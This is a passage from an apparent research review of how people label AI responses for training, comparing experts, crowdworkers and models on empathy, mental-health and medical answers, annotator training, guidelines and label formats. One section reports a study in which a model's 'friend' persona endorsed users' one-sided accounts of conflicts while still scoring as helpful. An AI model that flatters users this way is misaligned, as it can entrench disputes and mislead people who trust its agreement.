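- EPITOME, which consists of posts and replies from mental-health forums on Reddit.
- Perceived Empathy, in which people described a complicated personal situation and received one written reply.
- Lend an Ear, in which participants supported a partner who had a problem at work.

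Humans wrote all the supportive messages in the sample, so the study is about judging empathy in general, not in model responses. Each dataset had its own questions, for a total of 21, such as how far the supporter validated the other person's emotions or gave unsolicited advice. The experts were three of the paper's authors: two senior communications professors and a junior scholar who had trained with one of them.

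Agreement among the experts (Krippendorff's alpha) ranged from 0.29 to 0.78 across the 21 questions, with a median of 0.55. Among three models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), it ranged from 0.51 to 0.75, with a median of 0.60, but the models may share the same mistakes. Weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones, had a median of 0.58 between two experts, 0.60 between the experts' median score and Gemini's, and 0.33 between the experts' median score and the crowd's average.

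These figures overstate the problem for preference labels. The crowd gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. This difference in severity lowers weighted kappa but doesn't affect pairwise choices, so part of the gap between 0.58 and 0.33 would disappear in pairwise data, though the published medians don't show how much.

Some of the disagreement would remain, because the two groups sometimes gave the same words opposite meanings. In one conversation, the supporter replied, "we all wish things were different". The experts found this dismissive because it treated a personal trouble as something that happens to everybody. One crowdworker agreed, but others took it as validation, encouragement to say more, or a sign of understanding. In 48% of the Lend an Ear conversations that the experts rated as dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding.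 No two experts disagreed in this way. Some conversations had as many as 11 crowdworkers, which made it more likely that one would dissent, but the median was three, the same as the number of experts.

Kumar and colleagues suggest that lay annotators give supporters credit for meaning well, whereas experts judge what the message communicates. The experts' approach is better for training a chatbot, because crediting a chatbot with good intentions doesn't improve its responses. But the approach depends on a theory of good support that the three experts share, and their agreement doesn't show that the theory is right.

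Unlike most of the crowdworkers, the models were given an explanation of the framework and three conversations that the experts had already scored. This amounts to task training by the experts whose judgement the models had to match. Northwestern University's *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026), a news release on the study's publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, reports that models judged almost as well as experts and much better than non-experts. For the models, "almost as well" means reproducing the scores of these three experts.

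Later work by much the same team is more favourable to lay judges. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026) found that people often felt empathy without expressing it, but they reliably judged responses that met the experts' criteria to be more empathic. Lay annotators may therefore pick the better of two clearly different replies even if their scores on 21 fine-grained questions differ from an expert's.

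### Agreement that sounds like support

An empathic reply can still do harm. If a chatbot tells the grieving user from the earlier example that their mother is selfish and only wants a carer, the user may feel understood, but the reply accepts one side of a family dispute and may entrench it.

In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post once with no special instruction, once as a close friend and once as a licensed therapist. The researchers measured three behaviours in the replies. "Soothe" means comforting and reassuring the user. "Reframe" means offering another way to see the situation, including gentle disagreement. "Endorse" means agreeing with the user's account of why something happened or who was at fault, and intensifying the emotion.

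Two other models scored all the responses. Both personas soothed more than the ordinary responses did. The therapist persona also reframed more and endorsed less, while the friend persona reframed less and endorsed more. The differences were modest. On Endorse, the friend persona scored 0.21 standard deviations above the ordinary responses and the therapist persona scored 0.10 below them.

Chi and colleagues then asked people to look for the same behaviours. Two annotators from a university counselling programme independently coded 60 responses, a small sample for validating measurements on nearly 9,000. In a separate study, 94 American adults recruited through Prolific each read one post and its three responses, without knowing which persona had produced each one. About three lay raters judged each response. The table compares the two groups. A "hit" is a behaviour that both trained annotators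 marked as present and most lay raters saw. A "false alarm" is one that both trained annotators marked as absent but most lay raters reported.

| Behaviour | Agreement between trained annotators (kappa) | Reliability of one lay rater (ICC) | Lay hits | Lay false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soothe | 0.80 | 0.29 | 86% | 41% |
| Reframe | 0.69 | 0.27 | 67% | 20% |
| Endorse | 0.40 | 0.08 | 60% | 14% |

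Lay raters readily saw comfort, often where the trained annotators saw none. Similarly, Kumar and colleagues' crowdworkers gave higher scores for empathy. The lay raters were more likely to miss endorsement, identifying 18 of 30 instances.

The 60% hit rate for Endorse has a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 75%, which includes the hit rate for Reframe, so it is unclear whether endorsement is harder to spot than reframing. The trained annotators also had trouble with Endorse, with a kappa of 0.40 (interval 0.04 to 0.64). When Chi and colleagues averaged the scores within each group, lay and trained annotators agreed at 0.41, about as well as the two trained annotators agreed with each other. Averaging removes some individual error, so this doesn't show that one lay rater is as good as one counsellor. But it does suggest that endorsement is hard for both groups to judge and that a panel of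 lay raters can detect some of it.

The same lay raters scored each response for helpfulness from 0 to 4. The averages were 2.73 for the ordinary responses, 2.87 for the friend persona and 2.78 for the therapist persona, with no detectable difference. Chi and colleagues conclude that preference-based evaluation can miss endorsement. But some raters may have noticed the endorsement and not minded it. The personas also differed only modestly in how much they endorsed, so even raters who noticed and disapproved might have given them similar scores.

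Labels derived from these scores would barely distinguish the friend from the therapist. Training on them would do little to discourage endorsement, but the scores are not evidence that training would encourage it. A developer who wants less endorsement would have to ask raters about it separately, after deciding when it is a fault. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that agreeing with someone who really has been treated unfairly can be good support.

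### Whether the user is the proper judge

A psychologist may seem presumptuous in overruling a user who felt helped, since the user knows their own situation and the conversation was for their benefit.

Kumar and colleagues' 2025 study gives this objection some support. For six questions in the Perceived Empathy data, the recipients of the support also rated it. Crowdworkers agreed with them more than experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 for crowdworkers and 0.11 for experts. The researchers caution that recipients and crowdworkers may both give generous scores, which would raise kappa even if they disagreed about which replies were better. A measure unaffected by overall generosity, such as correlation, would help separate the two explanations. Even taken at face value, a kappa of 0.33 means that crowdworkers are a poor substitute for recipients.

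The objection therefore supports asking users themselves, but most preference labels come from other people. Chi and colleagues' lay raters, for example, were reading replies to strangers' troubles, so overruling them is not the same as overruling the people in distress.

Users' own ratings also don't measure everything about a reply. Suppose the grieving user gets a reply that mentions bereavement leave, takes their side against their mother and leaves them feeling much better. The user has the final word on how they felt that evening. In Coyne's terms, their rating is the best available evidence of satisfaction, and perhaps also carries some authority.

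A specialist's label is better evidence than the user's of whether the reply described the leave rules correctly. The user probably asked because they didn't know the rules, and feeling reassured doesn't show that the reply was correct. A developer can also check the specialist's label against the rules. If the reply was wrong, the user's satisfaction makes the error more dangerous, because a satisfied user has less reason to seek a second opinion.

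When the reply arrived, neither the user nor a counsellor could know whether, a year later, the user would have repaired the relationship with their mother or stopped speaking to her. The counsellor's label is therefore a prediction, and its value depends on how often such predictions come true. Chi and colleagues argue that endorsement could reinforce a harmful view of events and escalate a conflict, but they did not measure what happened to anyone afterwards. Specialists can also disagree about such predictions, as psychiatrists sometimes do when judging the same response.

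Users' own judgements still matter to some extent even when a specialist's prediction is sound. Someone who has had a terrible day may want an hour of sympathy and accept that it solves nothing. A counsellor can tell them the likely downsides of that sympathy, but not how much they value being comforted.

A developer could collect these judgements separately by asking users for a rating immediately, having specialists check the factual claims, and contacting users again some weeks later. The follow-up is the difficult part because many users won't reply, and those who received warm agreement may have been in worse conflicts to begin with. To find out whether endorsement does harm, the developer would have to assign the two kinds of reply at random, with consent and with safeguards for people at risk. Without such data, a specialist's objection to a comforting reply is an informed prediction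 and deserves less confidence than the same specialist's correction of a dose or a deadline.

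## Why experts disagree with one another

People with the same qualifications often judge the same response differently, so hiring specialists doesn't settle which label is right. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) reports an extreme case, in which three certified psychiatrists agreed so little about mental-health responses that the paper questions whether expert labels can serve as ground truth in this field.

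### Three psychiatrists and 360 responses

The research team wrote 90 messages from imaginary users, covering ten risks such as supporting suicidal thoughts, colluding with delusions and punishing behaviour related to ADHD. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each replied to every message. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes together going through the scales, rating practice examples and discussing their differences. Each then scored responses alone, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) on eight factors, without knowing which model had written them.

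The table shows ICC(2,1), the reliability of a single psychiatrist's score, and each psychiatrist's average score. A score of 5 on the two harm factors means no foreseeable harm.

| Factor | ICC(2,1) | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 |
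| Correctness | 0.204 | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 |
| Actionability | 0.274 | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 |

Under the guideline the researchers used, an ICC below 0.40 is poor, and every factor falls short of it. (Kumar and colleagues' three communication experts agreed much better about empathy, but they shared a theory of good support.)

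The psychiatrists' disagreement was among the highest on topics where mistakes are most dangerous. The average deviation between their scores was 0.60 points for responses about suicidal thoughts and 0.57 for self-harm, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. According to the paper's abstract, disagreement was highest for suicide and self-harm, but the results show slightly more disagreement about hallucinations than about suicide.

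In interviews afterwards, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Rater A asked first whether a response could hurt someone, and generally passed those that avoided harm. Rater B cared most about empathy and practical next steps, because someone who gets a cold reply may close the chat and not try again. Rater C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, and wanted the model to state its limits explicitly. Jafari and colleagues call these approaches safety-first, engagement-centred and culturally informed. They conclude that the raters disagreed on principle and that better calibration could not resolve the disagreement.

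### How much of it is severity

Rater C gave a 2 for boundaries to 332 of the 360 responses (92%). Among the responses that Rater A gave a 4, Rater C gave a 2 to 96%, which Jafari and colleagues cite as evidence of fundamentally different standards. But 96% is close to Rater C's overall rate, so Rater C's scores varied little with Rater A's.

Turning these scores into preference labels would hide almost all of this conflict. In about 85% of randomly chosen pairs, Rater C would have scored both responses 2 and so would have no preference between them. But the labels would lose Rater C's opinion that nearly all the responses set poor boundaries, which a developer would surely want to know.

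The severity offset also explains why Krippendorff's alpha for boundaries was negative (−0.203). If each psychiatrist had given every response their own average score, the offset alone would have made alpha about −0.5 (using squared differences). Jafari and colleagues interpret the negative alpha as one rater scoring high when the others scored low, but the ICC for boundaries is slightly positive, so the psychiatrists' scores tended, if anything, to rise and fall together.

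Jafari and colleagues do not report how similarly the psychiatrists ranked the responses, but we can make a rough estimate for boundaries. The three psychiatrists' average scores have a variance of about 0.82, and Rater A's own scores had a variance of about 0.5. If Rater A's variance is typical of all three, removing the differences between their averages would raise reliability from 0.087 to about 0.23, which is a large improvement but still poor. On correctness and active listening, the averages are already close, so the differences between them probably explain little of the low reliability.

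No rater scored the same response twice, so the study can't show how much of the remaining disagreement comes from raters being inconsistent with themselves. The responses may also have been too similar in quality to rank reliably, since most of the averages in the table are between 3.5 and 4.8. A set that included some very bad advice would probably have produced a higher ICC from the same three people.

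### A school of thought or a person

The study has only one psychiatrist for each approach, so their disagreements could reflect either the approaches or individual habits. The psychiatrists' training also overlaps a good deal. All three list a biopsychosocial orientation and cognitive behavioural therapy, and two are child psychiatrists. To show that the approaches matter, researchers would need to recruit several psychiatrists from each and find more agreement within the groups than between them.

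The scores don't fit the approaches neatly either. Jafari and colleagues describe Rater C as demanding overall and as seeing more potential harm than the other two raters. But a high score on their scale means less harm, so Rater C judged the responses least harmful while being the strictest about boundaries and empathy. A rater could hold both views, but they don't form the unified outlook that the paper describes.

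Experts' explanations of scores they have already given may also be unreliable in general. Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, trained a small language model to predict how each of nine technology specialists would score business proposals. Giving the model a specialist's written criteria as well as background information about the specialist made its predictions less accurate for seven of the nine. The researchers suggest that experts rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words, or that the criteria were partly later rationalisations. The model may also have been bad at using the criteria. Still, the psychiatrists' interviews may not describe how they chose their scores.

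Lin and colleagues also asked specialists to score some proposals again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, and the rest moved by one point. Lin and colleagues do not report how many scores this covers, and the percentages could come from as few as eight. This is weak evidence of how often specialists change their scores, but it suggests that some disagreement between experts may come from individual experts scoring inconsistently.

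### What averaging can fix

Across all factors together, one psychiatrist's score had a reliability of 0.269. The Spearman–Brown formula gives 0.525 for the average of three psychiatrists and 0.77 for the average of nine, which would be excellent by the researchers' guideline. For boundaries alone, reaching 0.75 would require averaging 32 psychiatrists' scores.

A larger panel makes the average more repeatable, but the average may still be the wrong target. If Rater A gives a response 4 for boundaries and Rater C gives it 2, the average is 3. The rubric defines a 3 as a response with a partial disclaimer that is still slightly too directive, but neither psychiatrist judged the response that way. A large panel's average is useful to a developer who wants to know the profession's average opinion, but less useful to one who wants a model to follow a coherent standard of care, because the average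 view may not be one that any psychiatrist holds.

### Physicians and the form of the question

Larger studies of physicians show less extreme disagreement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians from HealthBench, OpenAI's evaluation of health responses. Each judgement recorded whether a physician thought a response met one written criterion. Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, most of which had only two judges. Because 77% of all judgements were "met", the corresponding kappa is only a little under 0.4. Borgohain and Mariathas cite HealthBench's own paper as reporting 55–75% agreement between physicians.

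Differences in physicians' overall strictness accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in these judgements. A yes-or-no question about one criterion probably leaves less room for differences in strictness than a five-point scale, and one unusual rater can more easily dominate a panel of three. The criterion accounted for another 15.8%, which leaves 81.8% unexplained. Borgohain and Mariathas treat this remainder as noise in how physicians judge individual cases, but their model has no term for the response itself, so the remainder also includes real differences between good and bad responses. Their disagreement rate implies that about 60% of the total variation comes from physicians disagreeing about the same case.

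The same physicians can agree well on one type of judgment and poorly on another. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), ten physicians' judgments of whether answers were correct had an average kappa of 0.61, but their ratings of how difficult the questions were had an alpha of only 0.21.

Experts' agreement also depends on whether they judge whole answers or single sentences. In *CQA-EVAL*, Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) hired six physicians to rate 300 answers to real patients' questions, a third from doctors and the rest from GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three physicians rated each answer as a whole and also rated up to six of its sentences separately. The table shows their agreement on a three-point scale, measured by Randolph's kappa, which assumes that chance agreement depends only on the number of options.

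| Question | Whole answer | Single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Is it medically correct? | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| Does it address the question? | 0.71 | 0.32 |
| Does it communicate risks? | 0.24 | 0.43 |

Physicians can judge a sentence's correctness largely in isolation, but its relevance depends on what the rest of the answer covers. The correctness figures overstate agreement, because nearly all the sentences were correct and Randolph's kappa does not adjust for that. The gain for risks is also uncertain, because kappa was only 0.27 when the researchers instead counted an answer as adequate if any sentence mentioned a risk.

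The rating format also changed how the doctors' answers compared with the models' on correctness. The doctors' answers scored 0.78 out of 1 when physicians rated each answer as a whole, well below the two models, but 0.99 when rated sentence by sentence. Bologna and colleagues suspect that physicians marked down the doctors' shorter answers for offering less detail, even though the question was about correctness.

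The physicians may have agreed so little about risks because they found it hard to decide what an answer should have warned about. When each re-rated six answers at the end of the study, their whole-answer ratings on risks matched their own earlier ones in 47% of cases. Two different physicians agreed about 49% of the time (equivalent to a kappa of 0.24 with three options). The repeat test was very small, but it gave no sign that the physicians held firm, opposing views.

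### Four causes of disagreement

Apart from inconsistency, experts can disagree because they lack information about the user, interpret a criterion differently, accept different levels of risk, or have different ideas of good practice. No study has measured how much each of these causes contributes, and rubrics help with some more than others.

Missing context leads experts to imagine different users. Suppose a user asks only whether they can take ibuprofen for a headache. A physician who pictures a healthy 25-year-old may accept a simple yes, while one who pictures a 70-year-old with kidney disease will not. In HealthBench, physicians split on 28.0% of cases where the user's message was ambiguous or incomplete, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where medicine had no settled answer. Physicians can apparently agree on how to judge a response to an open medical question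 if they know what the user is asking. However, the comparison did not control for which criteria the physicians were applying, and this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

A better rubric can't supply the user's age or medical history. Researchers who write their own test messages can add these details. With real users' messages, a rubric can at least specify whether a response should get credit for asking about them.

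Vague criteria are the easiest cause to fix. *ClinConsensus* (2026), an evaluation of Chinese medical models, had two groups of physicians apply the same criteria to the same responses. They often disagreed about plausible responses that did not state explicitly when to seek emergency care or how to follow up. If a response says "see a doctor if it gets worse", one physician may count this as emergency advice and another may not. A rubric that requires the response to name at least one emergency symptom would resolve this disagreement.

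Part of the psychiatrists' disagreement about boundaries may also have arisen because their rubric combined disclaimers, referrals and diagnosis in a single score. It gave a 2 for having no disclaimer and straying into diagnosis or treatment plans, and a 4 for a clear statement of the model's role and a recommendation to seek professional care when needed. A response that recommends a therapist, makes no diagnosis and has no disclaimer fits neither description. Asking about the three criteria separately would probably have produced much more agreement, since it is easy to see whether a response has a disclaimer.

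Experts with different risk tolerance can agree on the facts and the rubric's wording and still choose different responses. Two psychiatrists might both think there is a small chance that a user who writes "I'm tired of everything" is suicidal. One wants the response to give a crisis line immediately in case the user is in danger, while the other worries that this will make an unhappy but safe user feel brushed off and stop talking. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), which describes a test of how chatbots respond to suicide risk, found a similar contrast. Clinicians gave matching ratings 48% of the time on whether a chatbot had detected risk, but only 36% of the time on whether it had acted appropriately. They had little training in the rubric, which the researchers have since revised, so unclear instructions may account for some of the gap.

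A rubric can reduce this disagreement by setting a threshold, for example by requiring a crisis line whenever a user mentions wanting to die. The labels become more consistent because the developer has decided how many false alarms to accept, not because the experts agree. *VERA-MH* (2026) makes a related choice by limiting its rubric to safety, leaving out whether a chatbot's support works as treatment. Clinicians using the rubric don't have to weigh safety against helpfulness, but a developer who wants a model to be both safe and helpful still does.

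Professional doctrine is the hardest cause to remove. Rater C thought a response should state outright that it comes from an AI and not a professional, because the model can't determine how isolated a user is or whom else they might consult. Rater A thought it was enough for a response not to claim to be therapy and to suggest professional help. With a clearer rubric, both could record that the disclaimer was missing and still disagree about how much that should count. The developer could write either view into the rubric, and trained annotators would probably follow it, but their agreement would not be evidence that the view was right.

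Jafari and colleagues recommend asking experts to state their approach before they start rating, and keeping the labels from each approach separate. A service with a known purpose, such as a crisis line, could then give more weight to experts whose approach suits it. Developers of a general chatbot can't choose an approach so easily, because the next user might be in crisis or just curious about ways to relax.

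## What training, instructions and screening change

The three psychiatrists still disagreed after ninety minutes of calibration, but a developer can also train annotators for longer, write clearer instructions, ask for labels in another form, or change whom it recruits and how it pays them. Most studies of these measures used classification tasks, in which annotators sort texts into defined categories. Gains on those tasks may not carry over to preference labels, because annotators choosing the better of two responses often have no definition of "better" to learn.

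### Three short training methods

Clark, August and colleagues (2021), in *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold*, asked Mechanical Turk workers whether a person or a machine had written a story, news article or recipe. Untrained workers were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2 and 49.9% when it was GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then trained new groups in one of three ways before they judged the GPT-3 texts, with 130 people for each combination of training and type of text.

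| Training | What workers received | Pay | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Basic instructions | $1.25 | 50% |
| Instructions | Advice to look for repetition and factual errors, and not to rely on grammar, spelling or style | $1.25 | 52% |
| Examples | Three practice texts, with the answer and an explanation after each guess | $1.75 | 55% |
| Comparison | The same practice texts, each beside a text from the other source | $2.25 | 53% |

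Only the examples produced a statistically significant gain, and even that gain was not significant for stories, news or recipes taken separately.

The examples changed what workers paid attention to. In samples of their explanations, the share of comments about content rose from 25% to 50%, while the share about form, such as spelling and style, fell from 47% to 33%. Workers also became more confident, with "definitely" answers rising from about 50% to 65%, three times the rise in accuracy. Agreement between workers stayed close to chance, with an alpha of at most 0.11, and the group that reached 0.11 was right only half the time.

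GPT-3 is long obsolete, and three practice texts are very little training. The experts in *Art or Artifice?* later recognised most machine-written stories, so some readers can do this, but those experts had spent years reading and writing fiction.

### Calibration over several rounds

Recent projects have trained annotators more thoroughly. Annotators label some items separately, meet to discuss their disagreements, and then label again.

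In *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026) trained seven graduate students in clinical psychology to classify features of counselling responses, such as whether a response gave advice or asked an open question. Three senior clinicians had written the scheme and agreed on reference labels. Between the first and second rounds, six of the students raised their average match with those labels from 74.2% to 78.8%, with individual gains of 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The seventh student's match fell by 0.9 points, and the researchers dropped that student from the panel. Including the seventh student lowers the average gain from 4.6 to about 3.8 points.

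The two students who improved most had started lowest of the six, so part of their improvement may reflect an unusually bad first round. The rounds used different items, according to the paper's appendix, so students could not rely on remembering the answers, but the second set may have been easier.

In *You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2025) had two annotators with expertise in psychology classify messages from people seeking emotional support by the psychological defence each message showed, such as denial or humour. Over four rounds of ten conversations each, the annotators' agreement (kappa) was 0.496, 0.426, 0.642 and 0.667. Each round had only about 115 messages, so the early dip could be chance.

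The annotators updated the codebook after every round, so the rise in agreement reflects both better-trained annotators and a better codebook. Na and colleagues can't say how much each contributed, and a new annotator given only the final codebook might do nearly as well or much worse. In the main project, the pair reached an agreement of 0.639 while a program suggested labels to both. Shared suggestions alone can raise agreement, because two people who accept the same suggestion agree even if it is wrong.

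### When candidates have seen the answers

A third project reported a much larger gain. For *DELICHESS* (Zhu, Karadzhov and colleagues, 2026), a dataset of group discussions about chess puzzles, 14 candidates from Prolific took a paid one-hour training session. They labeled each of 34 chat messages for its role in the discussion, for hedging, and for whether a similar message from an AI facilitator would be useful. They then saw the reference labels and revised their own.

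Among the 12 hired candidates, average agreement with the reference rose from 65.4% to 92.3%. Zhu and colleagues warn that the second figure measures how candidates responded to seeing the answers, not independent reliability. A later audit gives a better idea of how well the scheme worked. It compared the original labels for 12 of the 107 discussions with a new set made independently.

| Judgement | Kappa with the reference, first attempt | Kappa with the reference, after seeing it | Kappa in the independent audit |
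|---|---|---|---|
| What the message does | 0.554 | 0.916 | 0.715 |
| Whether the speaker hedges | 0.570 | 0.894 | 0.923 |
| Whether it would be useful | 0.357 | 0.842 | 0.610 |

The columns aren't strictly comparable, because the audit covers different messages and compares annotators with each other, but the pattern is plausible. Annotators could recognise hedging from words such as "maybe" and "I think", and their agreement on it in the audit was excellent. Usefulness is the closest of the three to a preference judgement, and agreement on it in the audit was well below the training figure.

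### Whose view the training teaches

The counselling and chess projects both measured progress by how closely annotators matched a reference. This is a sensible test if the developer wants to reproduce that reference.

Suppose a counsellor trains all 100 candidates from the earlier screening example, 60 of whom preferred warm replies to grieving users. The counsellor explains that grieving people should put off major decisions and that a good reply says so. Afterwards, 90 of the candidates choose the prudent reply, and agreement rises from about 52% to 82%.

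The labels are now better for applying the counsellor's standard to thousands of replies but worse for finding out which reply people would rather receive, because many annotators now report the counsellor's preference instead of their own. The 82% is the same in either case. OpenAI's screening for agreement with its researchers could exclude people with other views, whereas training keeps them in the pool and changes their answers.

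Some training is useful no matter whose view the labels are meant to capture. For example, lay annotators who learn that claims for unfair dismissal have short deadlines can notice when a response omits one, and most would want to know. A trainer can teach this fact without saying which response is better. Telling annotators how much a missing disclaimer should count, however, means taking a side on the kind of question the psychiatrists disagreed about.

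In Badawi and colleagues' project, reviewers learned to recognise a recommendation and to judge whether it was appropriate. The researchers' risk index counts any recommendation, even an appropriate one, as a sign that the model is taking over the user's coping. Reviewers could agree perfectly that a response contains a recommendation while many users, and some therapists, thought the recommendation was the best part of the response.

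A developer can measure the effect of training by keeping annotators' earlier labels and leaving some annotators untrained for comparison. If the trained annotators catch more verified errors, the training has improved their judgement. If they only agree with one another more often, the developer needs another reason to prefer their new labels.

### Prescriptive and descriptive instructions

Röttger and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of written instructions in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*. Prescriptive guidelines set out one belief for annotators to apply, while descriptive guidelines encourage annotators to give their own views, so that the dataset works like a survey.

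For the grieving user, a prescriptive guideline might read, "Choose the reply that avoids urging an irreversible decision." A descriptive one might read, "Which reply would you rather receive?" An annotator who chooses the reply urging a firm no has probably made a mistake under the prescriptive guideline but given a valid answer under the descriptive one, where correcting it would damage the data.

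The choice between prescriptive and descriptive guidelines depends on what the labels are for. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives content moderation as an example where prescriptive guidelines fit, because a moderation system has to enforce one policy. In Coyne's terms, prescriptive guidelines suit annotators who extend the designers' judgement, and descriptive ones suit annotators who supply evidence about what people prefer. Röttger and colleagues advise dataset creators to aim explicitly for one approach and document it. Preference projects can mix the two, as OpenAI's 2022 instructions did.

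High agreement under prescriptive guidelines doesn't show that the rules are good. To improve a rule, a developer needs to know which labels it produced. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that projects usually lose this information because annotators don't record which guideline they relied on, and proposes storing the relevant guidelines with each label. A developer could then find, for instance, the preference labels that depended on a rule about disclaimers and revisit only those if the rule changed.

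Annotators who depart from a guideline sometimes reveal a flaw in it. In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, Hartmann (2026) asked people to classify uses of "they" in Reddit comments as plural, generic or referring to one specific person. The instructions said that "everyone" and "no one" were plural, but many participants classified them as generic, apparently because another part of the instructions described statements about "all X" as generic. Hartmann revised the scheme as a result. A calibration session beforehand might have taught participants to give the expected answer, and the inconsistency could have stayed in the scheme.

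Good instructions don't make untrained crowdworkers equivalent to trained coders. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 165 American crowdworkers classified texts using codebooks from published studies. They consistently agreed with the trained coders less than language models did. But each crowdworker saw only 20 texts and had little time to learn a codebook.

### The format of the question

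In the workshop paper *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested the effect of labelling format on real preference data. Thirty-three graduate students in computer science labelled 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's dataset, with two students on each pair. They did this twice, once by rating each response separately from 1 to 5, and once by viewing both responses and choosing one or neither. The study kept its instructions general to leave room for personal interpretation.

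The researchers converted the ratings into choices by taking the higher-rated response, with equal ratings counting as no preference.

| Comparison | Same label | Opposite responses chosen | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two students, converted ratings | 54% | 14% | 0.38 |
| Two students, direct choices | 59% | 19% | 0.40 |
| One student, ratings against direct choices | 60% | 12% | 0.50 |

Agreement was about the same in both formats, so the study does not support the common view that direct choices are more reliable. More surprisingly, students matched their own label in the other format about as often as they matched another student's label in the same format (last row). Most of the mismatches between a student's own labels involved a tie in one format, and students reversed their own preference less often than two students chose opposite responses.

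Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ratings and choices may measure different things, but no student repeated a task in the same format, so ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the difference. In the small ChatGPT retest described earlier, people favoured the same response only 68% of the time even though the format had not changed.

Only about a quarter of the items that sharply divided students in one format also did so in the other. If fixed differences in outlook caused most disagreement, the same two students should have disagreed about the same items both times. The small overlap is some evidence against a large role for background in these data, but the students all came from one course and may have had similar outlooks. Also, the researchers measured disagreement about ratings in one format and about choices in the other, so a strict student and a lenient one could rate an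 item differently but make the same choice.

Dsouza and Kovatchev dropped the most disputed items, which raised weighted kappa for direct choices from 0.43 to 0.72. They describe the remaining data as high quality, but the calculation is circular because they used agreement to decide which items to keep.

### Claimed and demonstrated expertise

Developers who want expert annotators sometimes rely on what annotators say about themselves. Hartmann's pronoun study suggests that this can fail completely. Unlike preference labelling, the task had an answer key, so Hartmann could measure accuracy directly.

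| Group | People | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific workers who declared skills in "English language" | 41 | 68.5% |
| Other Prolific workers | 25 | 69.0% |
| Local students with good results in linguistics classes | 7 | 80.8% |

The self-declared experts did no better than the other crowdworkers. Hartmann suspects that people did not understand "English language" to mean linguistics, and some may have meant only that they spoke English well. The result is therefore a reason to be wary of checkboxes on recruitment platforms, but it provides little evidence about the value of studying linguistics.

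The local students' lead is suggestive, but there were only seven of them, so it could be due to chance (p = 0.104). Two had also taken a course on gender and sexuality in English, which may have helped them with newer uses of "they". Nearly all the students were non-native speakers, so native fluency does not seem to have been much of an advantage.

Combining annotators' answers worked better than selecting the most accurate annotators. When Hartmann excluded people who did badly on items that required looking up the original discussion, then kept the more accurate half, average accuracy was 78.5%. Taking the most common answer from all the self-declared experts and students gave 86.2%. Voting works well here because each question has one correct answer and people make different mistakes, whereas a vote on preference labels would show what most annotators prefer.

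### Attention checks and bonuses

Developers insert attention checks, which are items with obvious answers, to catch annotators who aren't reading. Zhu and colleagues put one invented message into each of their 107 discussions as a check, and annotators labelled all 107 correctly. But kappa for usefulness was only 0.610 in the project's audit, so annotators can pass every attention check and still disagree about usefulness.

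*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), a study of labelling on subjective tasks, took its test questions from items on which earlier annotators had agreed very strongly. This is fair to the annotators, since a wrong answer probably means that they have misunderstood a category. But such questions can't measure how well someone handles contested items, and a developer who used contested items as tests would fail people for holding a minority view.

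Higher pay does not guarantee good labels. Hartmann paid Prolific workers £15 an hour, a very high rate for the platform, and they still averaged about 69%. The study had no lower-paid group, so it can't show whether the higher pay helped.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, analyse how to check and reward preference annotators when there is no correct answer. In their model, an annotator treats a share η of the items carefully and flips a coin for the rest. If a share p of the population prefers response A, the annotator chooses A with probability

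ηp + (1 − η)/2

The usual check compares an annotator's labels with an expert's. Suppose 70% of careful people, including experts, prefer response A to response B. A careful annotator and a careful expert then agree only 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while someone who labels by coin flip agrees with the expert 50% of the time. Telling the two annotators apart would take about 240 such pairs, with a 5% chance of passing the coin-flipper and a 20% chance of failing the careful annotator.

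Liu and colleagues instead propose checking whether annotators make the same choice when a comparison is repeated. If careful annotators do so 80% of the time, about 15 repeats would work as well. At the 68% found in the ChatGPT retest, it would take about 45. The check would miss someone who always picks the longer response.

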